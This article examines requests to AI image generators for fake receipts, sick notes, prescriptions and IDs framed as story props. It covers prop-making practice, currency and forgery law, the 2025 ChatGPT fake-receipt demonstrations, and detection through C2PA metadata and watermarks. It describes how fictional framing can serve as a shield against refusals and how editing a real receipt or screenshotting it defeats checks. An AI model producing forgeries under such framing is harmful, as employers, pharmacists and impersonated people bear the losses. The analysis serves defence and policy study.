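# Forged receipts, sick notes and ID documents requested from AI as story props

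## What a story prop has to do and what a forged document has to do

Since 2025, AI image generators have produced convincing receipts, doctors' notes, prescriptions and identity cards from written requests. Some users say they want these documents for a film, a novel or a game, which is called a *fictional framing*. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a restaurant receipt "for a short film", with two dinners, a bottle of wine, tax and a tip. The user may be shooting a scene in which a wife finds the receipt in a coat pocket, or may plan to submit it to an employer as a client dinner. The image could be identical in both cases.

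A made-up receipt in a character's coat pocket is a *prop document*, a made-up document that appears in a story and that the audience knows is fictional. The same receipt in an expense claim is a *forged document*, a false document that someone makes or alters so that someone else will accept it as genuine. The employer is then the *relying party*, the person or body that acts on a document.

### What convinces a viewer and what convinces an accounts clerk

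Film audiences barely look at paper props. Annie Atkins, a graphic designer who made props for *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and *Bridge of Spies*, told the podcast 99% Invisible that her pieces are "so fleeting" that viewers should register them only subconsciously. On *Bridge of Spies*, her team started checking that the dates on its prop newspapers matched the days of the week, but the prop master then decided to leave the dates off, because someone might spot a wrong date but nobody would look for a missing one. An accounts clerk, however, would probably send back an undated receipt.

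Accuracy can even spoil a prop. Britain's old five-pound note, the "white fiver", was blank on the back, but some set decorators prefer a version printed on both sides because a blank back can look "too proppy", as Atkins explains in AIGA Eye on Design's *So You Wanna Design for the Movies?* A bank teller of the period would have immediately recognized the two-sided note as a fake.

Props can be carefully detailed, just as forgeries can. For the stacks of office paperwork in *Bridge of Spies*, Atkins and her colleagues put real, legible text on the top sheets, along with typewritten notes and rubber stamps. They did this partly for the actors, since the camera was unlikely ever to show most of it in close-up. The amount of detail is therefore a poor guide to whether a document is a prop or a forgery, and the purpose of each detail is a better one. A stamp can make a desk look busy or make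 an actor feel at home in an office. Other details, called *checking details*, serve only to satisfy a relying party.

Forgery law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland also depends on whether someone is meant to rely on the document. Under the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, a person commits forgery by making a false document, intending somebody to accept it as genuine and, for that reason, act to their own or another person's "prejudice". The Act covers informal documents as well as formal ones, so a till receipt counts. The short film's receipt falls outside this definition as long as its maker intends it only for the screen.

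### Four documents and the people who act on them

Four kinds of document often come up in arguments about AI and forgery, and they differ considerably in who acts on them and who is harmed by a mistake.

| Document | Who acts on it | What they decide | Who loses if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense receipt | An employer's finance staff, or an insurer | Whether to repay the money | The employer or the insurer |
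| Sick note | An employer, school or university | Whether to excuse an absence, give sick pay or move an exam | The employer who pays for work nobody did, the colleagues who cover, the doctor whose name is on the note |
| Prescription | A pharmacist | Whether to hand over a medicine | Anyone who takes the medicine without a doctor's supervision, the insurer or health service that pays, the doctor whose name is on the form |
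| Identity document | A bank, an online service, a doorman | Whether to open an account or let someone in | The person whose details are on the card, the victims of any fraud run through the account, the business itself |

With a receipt, the organisation that decides whether to accept it also loses the money if it is forged. This is less true of documents further down the table. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription may lose nothing that day, and the harm falls on whoever takes the pills. The 1981 Act allows for this by defining prejudice to include both loss of property and the result of accepting a false document in the course of a duty. The latter seems to fit both the pharmacist and the doorman.

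Relying parties also differ in how closely they check documents. A doorman has only a few seconds to look at an ID by torchlight. A bank runs an *identity check*, known in the industry as KYC ("know your customer"), and software often does much of it. (The Act treats fooling a machine the same as fooling a person.) Kumar (2025), in *The Democratization of AI Image Generation*, an opinion piece for the computing association USENIX, reports that by 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit had recorded a rise in criminals using AI-generated documents to get past these checks. However, *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested publicly accessible models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, and found that they copied the surface look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. The paper is from January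 2026, and image models have improved since. Its finding also offers little reassurance to anyone who checks only the surface. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*, the danger lies where organisations only glance at paperwork, such as small compensation claims and the first screening of job applications. Most expense receipts and sick notes probably get a similarly brief look.

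### Why early image models could not draw a receipt

A few years ago the question hardly arose, because image models could not produce readable text. In 2022, the developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, listed "cannot render legible text" among its known limitations. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) traced much of the problem to the text encoder, the component that converts the user's words into numbers that guide image generation.

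Software splits the request into chunks called tokens before it reaches the encoder, and a common word is usually a single token. The encoder therefore receives something like an entry number for "dinner", with no information that the word has six letters or starts with a d. It still picks up some spelling during training. Liu and colleagues tested how much by giving models one word at a time and scoring whether they could write out its letters. T5-XXL, the encoder behind Google's image model Imagen, correctly spelled 66% of the most common English words, compared with 98% for ByT5-XXL, which takes in text byte by byte. The researchers then trained image models on both kinds of encoder and had them draw signs with one word on each. On rare words, the models with letter-level input beat competing systems by more than 30 percentage points.

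They also observed that errors became more common as the requested text grew longer, which was the main obstacle for paperwork. Suppose that a model draws each word or figure correctly 95% of the time and, as a simplification, that its errors are independent. It would get a one-word sign right 95% of the time, but a receipt with 40 words and figures only about 13% of the time (0.95^40).

The short film could often have used a slightly garbled receipt, which still looks like a receipt when it is out of focus beside a wine glass. The same receipt would not have worked for the expense claim, because a clerk reads it. Bad spelling was therefore an accidental safeguard that hindered forgers far more than film-makers.

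In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator for ChatGPT. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists rendering text reliably among the model's abilities, and within days users were posting fake restaurant receipts. By June 2026, researchers had built *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark for detecting text-heavy images from OpenAI's later model GPT-Image-2, whose readable, structured output can closely resemble real documents.

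### What "for a short film" tells the system

A user's claim that a requested document is a story prop proves very little by itself, because an honest film student and a dishonest salesman will type the same words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its published guidance for Claude that the model typically cannot verify users' claims about themselves or their intentions. Under the guidance, such claims still carry some weight, because a stated reason can make a harmless reading of a request more or less likely, and a person who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows. But Claude may decline a task that would do enough harm if the claim were untrue, even when the user is honest. For creative work, Anthropic asks the model to weigh the value of fiction against the chance that someone is using it "as a shield".

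The guidance suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, because the model will in effect respond to all of them the same way. In an invented example, 950 of the people asking for a receipt want a prop and 50 plan to claim a £60 dinner from their employers. If the model complies and every false claim succeeds, employers lose £3,000. If it refuses, 950 people go without a harmless picture. Each of those is a *false refusal*, and Anthropic counts refusing to engage with fiction among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. Many people would accept the £3,000 loss to prevent 950 false refusals. If the request were for a strong opioid prescription and the split were the same, 50 people would try to obtain the drug, and any of those attempts might end in an overdose. That risk is much harder to justify for the sake of 950 props. Nobody knows the real split, because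 people who lie to a chatbot are unlikely to admit it in a survey.

Consent supports the same conclusion. Anthropic lists it among the factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, and gives the example of a user who wants information that could hurt only that user. A cinema audience also consents to being fooled by a prop, but a forged receipt could harm an employer who does not know about the conversation and has agreed to nothing.

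A model can also partly comply by drawing the receipt for the film and leaving out details that only a clerk would check. This takes little from the 950 and may deny the 50 most of what they came for. How well it works depends on whether the details the film needs differ from those a clerk checks, which may vary by type of document.

### How an image request is handled

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report published alongside the model, describes how ChatGPT handles an image request in stages. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. If the request passes, a separate monitoring model examines the text together with any picture the user has uploaded. The combination matters because "change the name" is a harmless instruction unless it comes with something like a scan of a stranger's driving licence. The image model then draws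 the picture, and the monitor checks the result and can withhold it before the user sees it.

Software has to make nearly all of these decisions. OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, in November 2026. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that its users were by then creating about 4 billion images a week, which is roughly 6,600 every second.

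These checks can catch a lot, particularly when a user states a dishonest purpose outright or uploads somebody else's document. The receipt for the short film is a harder case. The early check relies on the user's word and can't confirm it with the director. The final check has only the image to assess, and the film student and the salesman both asked for a picture of a receipt. The difference appears later, when the student gives the file to an actor and the salesman attaches it to a claim.

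### Marks that travel with the image

An image file can, however, carry *provenance metadata*, a record of how the image was made. The common standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI explains that the standard combines this record with cryptographic signatures. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and they let software detect tampering with the record. An *invisible watermark* is a signal hidden in the pixels that software can detect but viewers cannot see. Google DeepMind's version is called SynthID. According to OpenAI, supported images from ChatGPT now carry both.

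Metadata can hold a fuller record than a watermark, but social platforms, editing tools and file conversions sometimes strip it out. OpenAI points out that a watermark may remain after the metadata is gone, though it can degrade too. Both help only if somebody checks for them. OpenAI runs a public page where anyone can test an image for the company's marks, but a finance assistant with 200 claims to approve has to know the page exists and think it worth the trouble.

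A receipt with no AI mark may still be forged, since the image may have lost its marks or come from a generator that adds none. C2PA metadata doesn't prove forgery either, because camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard to certify real photographs. Even a genuine receipt could carry an AI mark, as a small café might well design its receipts with ChatGPT. Still, a detected AI mark gives whoever is relying on the receipt a good reason to ring the restaurant.

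The marks don't harm the short film. A cinema audience can't see a watermark and wouldn't mind learning that a computer made the receipt in the coat pocket.

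## How film-makers and the law separate props from counterfeits

The rules for prop money in the United States, Britain and the euro area rely on differences that a cashier can see or feel, such as the wrong size, a blank back or the wrong material. These rules apply to everyone, including film-makers, regardless of how they intend to use the notes. A mark identifying a document as AI-generated, by contrast, protects an employer only if someone checks for it.

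### The rules for prop money

Until 1992, American law on pictures of money depended partly on their purpose. Printers could publish pictures of banknotes for purposes such as education, history and news, but generally not in advertisements. Congress then removed the list of purposes and kept the physical conditions, which are in section 504 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. A printed illustration of a banknote must be black and white. Its length and width must each be less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times those of the real note, and the printer must destroy the plates and negatives after their final use.

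Four years later, the U.S. Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, allowed colour illustrations of U.S. currency under regulation 31 CFR 411.1 (*Color Illustrations of U.S. Currency*, 1996). The size limits are the same, the illustration must be one-sided, and its maker must destroy everything used to produce it, including digital files.

The limits apply to length and width separately, so a copy at the lower limit covers about 56% of a real note's area (0.75 × 0.75), and one at the upper limit covers 225% (1.5 × 1.5). The San Francisco Fed's article *U.S. Currency's Starring Role in Film* misstates the lower limit as "75 percent smaller", which would shrink a note to a quarter of its length.

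The Secret Service first proposed that every colour illustration carry the words "non-negotiable" across its centre. All five public comments questioned this, and the agency dropped it. One comment also asked for exceptions for illustrations that plainly suggested no intent to defraud. The agency refused because it thought people would understand a single rule more easily, and it pointed out that some currency offences don't require such intent. A film-maker with full-size, two-sided notes therefore can't rely on nobody on set having planned to spend them.

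The most serious American counterfeiting offences require an intent to defraud. The U.S. Currency Education Program's *Currency Image Use* quotes the laws against making and passing counterfeit money, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

In Britain, section 18 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* makes it an offence to reproduce any part of a British banknote, at any scale, without prior written consent. The Bank of England's *Using images of banknotes* gives that consent to anyone who meets its conditions. The European Central Bank's *Images and reproduction rules* work similarly for the euro.

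| Authority | Length and width of a paper copy | Printed sides | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Secret Service (colour copies) | Under 75% or over 150% of the real note | One | Destroy plates, negatives and digital files after their final use |
| Bank of England | At most 75% or at least 125% | One | One of these: a clearly different material, a large "SPECIMEN" overprint, a slant of more than 20 degrees, or less than half the note showing |
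| European Central Bank | One-sided: at most 75% or at least 125%. Two-sided: at most 50% or at least 200% | One or two | A clearly different material makes a copy lawful at any size |

Small print does not excuse a note that breaks these conditions. Some sellers market "movie" or "prop" notes with misspellings such as "POONDS" or "Bank of Lagland", and the Bank of England holds these to the same conditions as any other copy. When the European Central Bank (2020) tightened the euro rules, it cited a growing number of copies that people might mistake for real money despite small lettering that described them as for movies or props only. Printing "For motion picture use only" on a note is like telling a chatbot that a receipt is for a short film, and a busy cashier may never read the label. The Bank of England does accept the word "SPECIMEN", but it must be in bold type, slanted across the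 centre and at least a third as long as the note.

Changing the portrait doesn't exempt an art department from the Bank's size rule either. The Bank bans novelty notes, such as ones with a celebrity's face, because people have accepted some of them as genuine. A copy must be exact or use none of the design. The euro rules go further by prohibiting even the possession or transport of copies that fail their conditions, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

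Filming real cash is often simpler. Section 504 of the U.S. Code expressly allows filming genuine notes for cinema and television, but anyone who makes prints from the film must follow the rules for illustrations or get the Treasury's permission. The Bank of England treats filming as digital reproduction. It accepts a shot of a genuine £20 note lying at a sharp angle on a bar, but a straight-on shot of the whole note would need "SPECIMEN" across it.

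### Rush Hour 2

During the filming of *Rush Hour 2* in Las Vegas, the crew blew up prop notes that were the same size as real ones and had a face value of about $1 billion. Some of the notes reached people who later spent them, according to the Associated Press' *Some finders cashing in their fake movie money* (2001). The Secret Service knew of 19 notes that had passed as real in Las Vegas and Los Angeles, and of another attempt in Minneapolis. Its agents seized more than $180 million in fake money in Las Vegas and $22 million from Independent Studio Services, the prop house that had made the notes. They ordered the company to stop production and wrote to ask every film company that had ordered its prop cash to return it.

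Gregg Bilson, who ran the prop house, gave Roos his side years later in *Dolla Dolla Bills Y'all*. The producers had ordered $100 bills, which implies about ten million of them, and extras took handfuls home as souvenirs. Bilson said a Secret Service agent had warned the producers halfway through that the money looked too real, but they carried on and never told him. If all 19 notes were hundreds, the shops that took them lost $1,900.

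That is a small loss, but the case explains why the rules apply to the note itself, whatever its maker intended. Bilson's company printed the money for a stunt, and the fraud began when a few strangers used it as real money. Under a rule based only on the printer's intentions, nothing would have been wrong until the first note reached a till. The San Francisco Fed cites a Secret Service estimate that people have passed more than $2 million in prop money since the early 2000s. Roos reports that many offenders buy the notes online, so film sets are not the only source.

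Pam Elyea, who co-owned another Hollywood prop house, said in Deseret News' *Agents target use of bogus movie cash* that the odd-sized bills the rules require look like "play money" on screen. But she accepted that the public more easily confuses realistic props with the real thing.

Prop houses have since found ways to supply cash that looks real on camera but would be hard to pass in a shop. Bilson's company stopped printing money and began selling stacks of blank paper, so that a production can put one real note on top and make the whole stack look like cash. RJ Rappaport, who runs a prop house in Atlanta, sells two main kinds of note. His background version is printed on both sides, and he insists that nobody could mistake it for money. His close-up version looks almost real on the front but is blank on the back, so anyone who turns it over will see that it is fake.

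Rappaport still works with some uncertainty, because the 1996 regulation covers "color illustrations" and doesn't mention film props. He says that the Secret Service issues no letters of approval, and that a prop maker can at most hope to be told the agency won't take action against him.

### How art departments make paper

Annie Atkins, the designer quoted earlier on the papers in *Bridge of Spies*, describes much of her film work as "really just forgery" in It's Nice That's *Designing film props is like specialising in forgery* (2026), referring to the craft. She told 99% Invisible that her team tries to start every prop from a real historical object, because what past craftspeople designed is usually more interesting than anything she could invent. The handwriting on the will in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* is based on a will she found during her research, which turned out to be Elvis Presley's.

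Most paper props are more mundane. Atkins has her workshop students make what she calls "the boring form", which might come from a hospital or a police station. Prop houses produce similar documents in bulk. The Earl Hays Press, which has served Hollywood since 1915, advertises more than 25,000 stock printed items on its *About Us* page, including driver's licences, passports and credit cards. The trade magazine Big Picture describes a graphics department at the Hand Prop Room whose eight staff routinely produce medical, legal and police documents. Requests for fake official documents are therefore an ordinary part of film-making, and a user's claim to need one for a story is quite plausible.

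**Names and numbers.** The most reliable difference between professional props and forgeries is whom they name. Before shooting, a production "clears" its props, which means checking whether anything on them belongs to someone who might object or sue. *Character Names, Addresses, Phone Numbers, License Plates*, from the film school CalArts, tells students to invent every name in a fictional work and make sure no real person with that name shares the character's age, address and job. Students may not use real addresses or phone numbers, but they can use 555-0100 to 555-0199, which American phone companies never assign. Specialist firms check names for larger productions, though the screenwriter John August, who handled clearances as an intern at Universal, says small projects can do it themselves.

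Atkins explains in Monotype's *Creative Characters S2 E15* that art departments often take names for props from the crew list, because the production already has legal clearance to use them. The doctor's name on a sick note, for example, may belong to an electrician on the crew.

Invented businesses need checking too. WIPO's *Rights Clearance* (2026), a guide for independent film-makers from the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that many producers prefer fictional brands to real ones. It advises them to search trademark registers first, because an invented name may resemble a registered one. British productions call this a "neg check". Challis says in *Copyright in Graphics made for Film & TV* that the depth of the check depends on the item's role in the story. A magazine's title gets more scrutiny if the magazine belongs to a murderous housewife than if it is one of ten in a doctor's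 waiting room. A checker may also clear a title only for the region or decade in which the story takes place.

Clearance is meant to protect producers from lawsuits and help them get insurance, not to stop fraud, but it also removes much of what someone relying on the document could confirm. If the short film's receipt comes from a cleared, invented restaurant with a 555 number, an accounts clerk who rings the number or searches for the address will find nothing. A forger needs a real restaurant that the clerk can look up. The protection fails when the clerk checks nothing, and it may be missing altogether when a film-maker asks an AI system for a receipt and doesn't notice that it names a real restaurant. WIPO warns producers that colleagues may use AI tools without telling them, and that the results may infringe other people's rights.

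WIPO recommends that producers license police badges and other government symbols or design new ones, since some countries have special rules about them. Stanford CIS (2012), a law school centre on internet and society, calls it a myth that American film-makers need permission to name or depict a real law enforcement agency. These positions are compatible, because a cautious producer with worldwide distribution has reasons to invent a badge even if American law would allow the real one.

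A *hero prop* is one that matters to the plot and gets its own screen time. It is usually named in the script, but when the scene is just described as an "office", the art department has to work out what should be on the desks. Atkins guesses that around 90% of what she makes is background. She says background props can have a little less detail, but set decorators don't want anything on the set that looks wrong.

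Even a hero prop only has to be accurate in ways that serve the story. British broadsheets of the early 1900s filled their front pages with small advertisements. Atkins tells directors this, but nearly all of them still ask for a big headline, because the audience can see from it in a second that there is a war on. Cost can also limit accuracy. Atkins recalls in AIGA Eye on Design that, for a series about the *Titanic*, her team copied the ship's menus without the original photographs because the production could not afford the licence fee. An employer or a bank checking a document would not accept either kind of change.

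Film crews shoot scenes out of order and sometimes reshoot them, so art departments keep spares and make matching replacements. Atkins logs how she stained each paper prop in case she has to repeat the colour months later. The production of *The Grand Budapest Hotel* had hundreds of pink boxes made for Mendl's, a fictional bakery. A small change in the American currency rule also matters for reshoots. The U.S. Secret Service first proposed that makers destroy their files "immediately" after final use, then removed the word when a commenter objected.

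Props can themselves be forged. Atkins remembers people stepping over the Mendl's boxes on the floor, but the boxes later became collectors' items, and sellers began to pass off imitations as boxes from the set. She could tell the difference because she had accidentally put an extra "t" in "pâtisserie" on the real ones, which the film-makers corrected digitally wherever an audience could read it. A buyer who pays for a "genuine" Mendl's box is a relying party, and can check it for the spelling mistake.

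### The tests for other documents

A size rule works for money because a central bank issues each note in one known design. Restaurant receipts and doctor's letters have no standard size, so a rule can't require props to be 25% smaller. For most documents other than money, the law has to consider what people intend, what the document appears to be, or both.

The film student's receipt is not a forgery, however realistic it looks, because the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* requires an intent "to induce somebody to accept it as genuine". Inventing the restaurant would not protect the salesman, because a document can count as false under the Act even if its supposed author never existed. If an extra steals the student's receipt and claims the dinner on expenses, the student has still not committed forgery, but the extra may be guilty of the separate offence of using a false document.

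The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess "any article for use in the course of or in connection with any fraud", and it defines articles to include electronic data. Prosecutors can therefore act over an image of a receipt on a phone before anyone submits a claim. The words "for use" limit the offence to articles intended for fraud, so the film student can lawfully keep the same image.

A second offence in the 2006 Act covers people who make or supply such articles, either intending them to be used in fraud or knowing that they are "designed or adapted" for fraud. The second test makes the object's design relevant, as well as the supplier's intent. A prop house that sells a stack of hospital forms faces little legal risk, because the forms are clearly useful for dressing a set. A supplier would find it harder to explain a feature that no camera could pick up and no actor would notice.

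Britain also has a stricter rule for identity papers. The Identity Documents Act 2010 makes it an offence to have a false identity document "without reasonable excuse", even if the holder has no plan to use it. A film shoot would presumably count as a reasonable excuse, but it would not cover an extra who kept a prop ID card afterwards.

Section 1028 of title 18, an American federal law, punishes anyone who "knowingly and without lawful authority" produces a false identification document. The definition covers documents of a kind commonly accepted as identification that appear to come from a government but do not. The maker must know what he or she is making, but need not intend to deceive anybody. Intent does matter for some other offences in the section. Possessing five or more false documents is an offence only if the holder means to use or transfer them unlawfully, and possessing a template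 or computer file for making them is an offence only if the holder intends someone to use it for that.

Read literally, the production offence could cover a prop master who orders a lifelike California driving licence. Unlike section 504, which deals with currency, the section has no exception for films. Its express exception covers authorised law enforcement and intelligence work. The prop master's best argument from the text is probably that ordinary film-making is not "without lawful authority", a phrase the statute leaves undefined. Companies such as the Earl Hays Press openly advertise licences and passports, which suggests the authorities tolerate the trade, but tolerance gives less certainty than a written exemption. The ID seller OnlyFake announced that its templates were for films, but such a statement does not by itself make the sales legal.

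Government seals bring a further risk. Section 506 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who "falsely makes, forges, counterfeits" the seal of a federal agency or a facsimile of it. The section requires "fraudulent intent" for possessing or selling such a seal, but does not use those words for making one, though a court might read "falsely" as requiring some dishonesty. Section 505, which covers court seals, is easier on film-makers because it applies to people who forge a seal to authenticate a document or legal proceeding, and props are not made for that purpose.

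A designer can avoid most of these doubts by inventing the issuer as well as the holder. *The Grand Budapest Hotel* takes place in the fictional country of Zubrowka. Even with a seal, a portrait and an elaborate border, all shown in close-up, a Zubrowkan passport would probably fall outside section 1028 because it wouldn't appear to come from a real government.

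## The restaurant receipts ChatGPT drew in March 2025 and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI released a new image generator for ChatGPT on 25 March 2025 and presented it as a practical tool. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) contrasted the "surreal, breathtaking scenes" that existing systems could produce with the "workhorse imagery" people use to share information, such as logos and diagrams. The generator, built into the GPT-4o model, could put accurate text in a picture and handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Users could also upload their own pictures and ask for changes. These abilities suit a restaurant receipt, which is mostly short lines of text in a familiar layout.

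### The steakhouse receipt and the versions that followed

Four days later Deedy Das, a principal at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, posted on X a picture of a crumpled receipt from Epic Steakhouse, a real restaurant in San Francisco. It showed the restaurant's location, a list of dishes, a subtotal, tax, a tip and a total of $277.02. Das had given the model the restaurant's name and address. He wrote that too many verification checks rely on "real images" as proof, and added, "That era is over." By 3 April the post had more than 2.3 million views, according to The Daily Dot's *‘The era of fraud is here’* (2025).

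The arithmetic was better than many people expected. Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025) noted a correct subtotal and a tip calculation. One X user pointed out that the dishes were too cheap, because nothing at Epic costs less than $10, and Das agreed. Another, Michael Gofman, complained that the letters were too perfect and seemed to hover above the paper instead of bending with its creases. He posted his own version with food stains and a grainier look, which Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts* judged much better.

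The complaint about prices would matter to an accounts clerk who looked up the menu, but hardly any film audience would notice. But the hovering letters would spoil a close-up in a film as well as an expense claim. The stains don't reveal much about anyone's purpose either, since Annie Atkins also stains her paper props.

A more convincing example came from France. Raphael Chenol gave ChatGPT a genuine receipt from the Hippopotamus steakhouse, asked it to change the price and date, and posted the result on LinkedIn. Black Dot Research's *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025) found it far more realistic than Das's receipt because it started from a real photograph. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* also concluded that altering an existing receipt worked best. This is probably because the model had so little left to generate. International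 Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Can Make Fake Receipts So Good, They're Dangerous* called the French receipt "AI-created", although ChatGPT had only altered a genuine one.

An art department adapting the same receipt would replace the restaurant's name and address to clear the prop for use, and could usually leave the date and prices alone. Chenol's demonstration instead kept the restaurant and changed the details that determine whether an employer pays, and how much. A film about a real expenses scandal might need an edit like that, but probably few other stories would.

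### What reporters found when they tried it

Several publications ran their own tests within days. TechCrunch made a bill for an Applebee's restaurant in San Francisco, and International Business Times UK reports that the total had a comma where the decimal point should have been. The sums on TechRadar's receipt were wrong, and its reporter found such fakes "a little too clean". An image generator draws digits much as it draws the creases in the paper, so neatly printed figures may not add up.

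On 2 April an X user posted another fake receipt, with a screenshot of a detection tool rating it unlikely to be AI-generated. He wrote that every detection tool had failed, though the screenshot showed only one. Commenters then found that the numbers didn't quite add up and that the menu had a typo. They did better than the tool in this case, but one receipt is little evidence about detection software in general.

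Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) describes a test with a real chain, Philz Coffee. The first receipt, for two coffees, had a false address and lacked the logo and the chain's distinctive drink names. When the reporter called it "pretty unbelievable" and asked for changes, ChatGPT readily added the logo. Black Dot Research, a fact-checking group in Singapore, asked for a receipt in its own name and got one that looked plausible at a glance but had the wrong phone number and an inaccurate logo.

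The first Philz receipt was arguably better for a film than the second. An audience can see from it that two people had coffee, and it has no logo for the production to clear. Its faults would matter mainly to someone who compared it with a genuine Philz receipt. The second version would probably cause a film-maker more trouble, although it was more useful for cheating.

The same reporter asked ChatGPT for a copy of a New Jersey driver's licence. It refused and instead offered a generic identity card with a fictional name, which the reporter thought "not super believable". Offering a generic card is close to what an art department would do, and ChatGPT could similarly have offered a coffee receipt from an invented café.

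These tests showed what the generator could draw, but not whether people were using it for fraud. Axios' sources, who included researchers and security companies, had seen no clear cases of fraud with images from the new tool, and Black Dot Research had found no verified cases by 2 April. By the autumn, the expense-software company AppZen was reporting AI-made receipts among the fraudulent documents it caught.

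### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI gave several outlets much the same answers that spring. Its spokesperson Taya Christianson told TechCrunch that all of the company's images include metadata showing that ChatGPT made them, and that it "takes action" when users break its usage policies, which ban fraud. She said OpenAI's goal is to give users "as much creative freedom as possible". She also suggested honest uses for fake receipts, which the Daily Dot lists as financial literacy teaching, art projects and advertising.

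OpenAI also told TechRadar that it monitors images "on and off our platform" and has internal tools to check whether its own products made them. It promised to keep refining its policies "to balance creative freedom with preventing misuse".

In February 2024, more than a year before the receipts, OpenAI cautioned that C2PA metadata was no "silver bullet", Silicon Republic reported at the time. Taking a screenshot could remove it. Photographing the image also removes it, according to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025).

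The Decoder pointed out that reading the metadata takes a special verification tool, which few people approving expenses would have been using in March 2025. TechRadar's reporter doubted that the safeguard would do "the slightest thing" to stop fraud.

That was too pessimistic. Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, built a check in 24 hours that reads a receipt file's metadata and flags signs of AI generation. Ramp's Dave Wieseneck, quoted in Accounting Today's *Ramp releases tool to detect AI-generated receipts*, compared the check to locking your front door, which puts off a casual thief but not a professional burglar. The comparison seems fair. An employee who submits ChatGPT's original file may well get caught if the employer's software checks for signs of AI generation. Other companies took longer to offer detection. Expensify added it in April, and SAP Concur extended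 a similar feature to all users of its auditing tool in September.

Missing metadata is also a poor warning sign, because employees routinely photograph paper receipts with their phones and most of those photos have no C2PA record either. A clerk who treated every unmarked receipt as suspect would have to call restaurants about many genuine ones.

Platforms can read the C2PA record in a publicly posted image such as Das's and label the image, but this doesn't help an employer who receives the file by email. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms. All eight removed the C2PA record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Labelling had improved by March 2026. IPTC, a standards body for the news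 media, reported on a study by the publication Indicator in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every OpenAI image and video.

**Action against users.** OpenAI can only punish a breach it knows about, and it normally can't see an employer's expense system. The employer sees the claim but not the conversation with ChatGPT. Someone would have to match the claim to the conversation, and the replies these outlets printed didn't explain how that would happen or how many users OpenAI had acted against.

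OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had built an internal search tool that uses technical attributes of its images to help verify where they came from. But employers couldn't use the tool, and The Decoder noted that it was unclear who at OpenAI used it, or when. OpenAI did not open its public checking page until May 2026. That July it added a way for organisations to build the check into their own software, so they don't have to upload receipts one by one.

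OpenAI explains on its help page that a match does not identify who created an image or why. But the employer can often work that out from the claim.

**Creative freedom and the suggested uses.** Christianson was right that fake receipts have honest uses. A teacher could use one to show how tax and a tip change the price of a meal. But the lesson works just as well with an invented restaurant. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, suggests using AI to produce sample invoices for training, with a placeholder company and no real client information. The Decoder made a realistic receipt for "The Decoder Bar", with shadows and creases, so a receipt with an invented name can still look real.

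A restaurant advertising itself would want its own name on the receipt and can give permission for that, which another user requesting the same receipt usually can't. An artist may have good reason to name a business without permission, for instance to mock its prices. Fraud training may also need real names so that clerks can practise comparing a suspect receipt with a genuine one from the same restaurant. A blanket ban on real names would therefore prevent some legitimate uses, but most of the uses OpenAI suggested would still be possible.

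Using a real business's name on a fake receipt can also cause trouble when nobody files a claim. In the summer of 2026, a fake receipt for €689,235.43 from Le Club 55, a restaurant on the French Riviera, spread on X. The Spanish caption joked that the writer had mistaken the figure at the end for the phone number. The restaurant told Lead Stories that it sold none of the items listed and that the logo was not its own (*FAKE 689,235.43 EUR Receipt From Le Club 55 In St. Tropez*, 2026). An invented restaurant would have weakened the joke, but no real one would have had to issue a denial.

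OpenAI's list left out story props, although they fit its stated aims fairly well. In its launch post, OpenAI named game development among the valuable uses it wanted to support. TechRadar's reporter independently suggested using fake receipts as props "for real or virtual staging".

### What OpenAI had tested before the release

The system card addendum that OpenAI published with the generator does not mention receipts, forged documents or fraud. It states that rendering text brings "both utility and risk", but its detailed discussion covers child safety, artists' styles, public figures, bias, erotic content, violent or hateful imagery and instructions for illicit activities. OpenAI had added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist, but the addendum mentions no similar refusal for receipts in the name of a real restaurant.

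The nearest category, illicit activities, covers images that give advice or instructions about weapons, violence or crimes such as theft. A fake receipt gives no instructions, so a generator could score perfectly on this test and still draw one for anyone who asked. OpenAI also tested this category with only 25 examples written by people and 309 generated automatically, compared with 1,266 and 1,627 for violent, abusive or hateful imagery.

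OpenAI may have considered forgery even though the addendum omits it. Its usage policies banned fraud, and ChatGPT's refusal to copy a driver's licence a week after the launch suggests that some rule about identity documents was already in place. The addendum is a summary, and OpenAI may have run tests that were left out of it. But the addendum contains nothing about how the company weighed the risk of forged paperwork, and the receipts appeared four days later.

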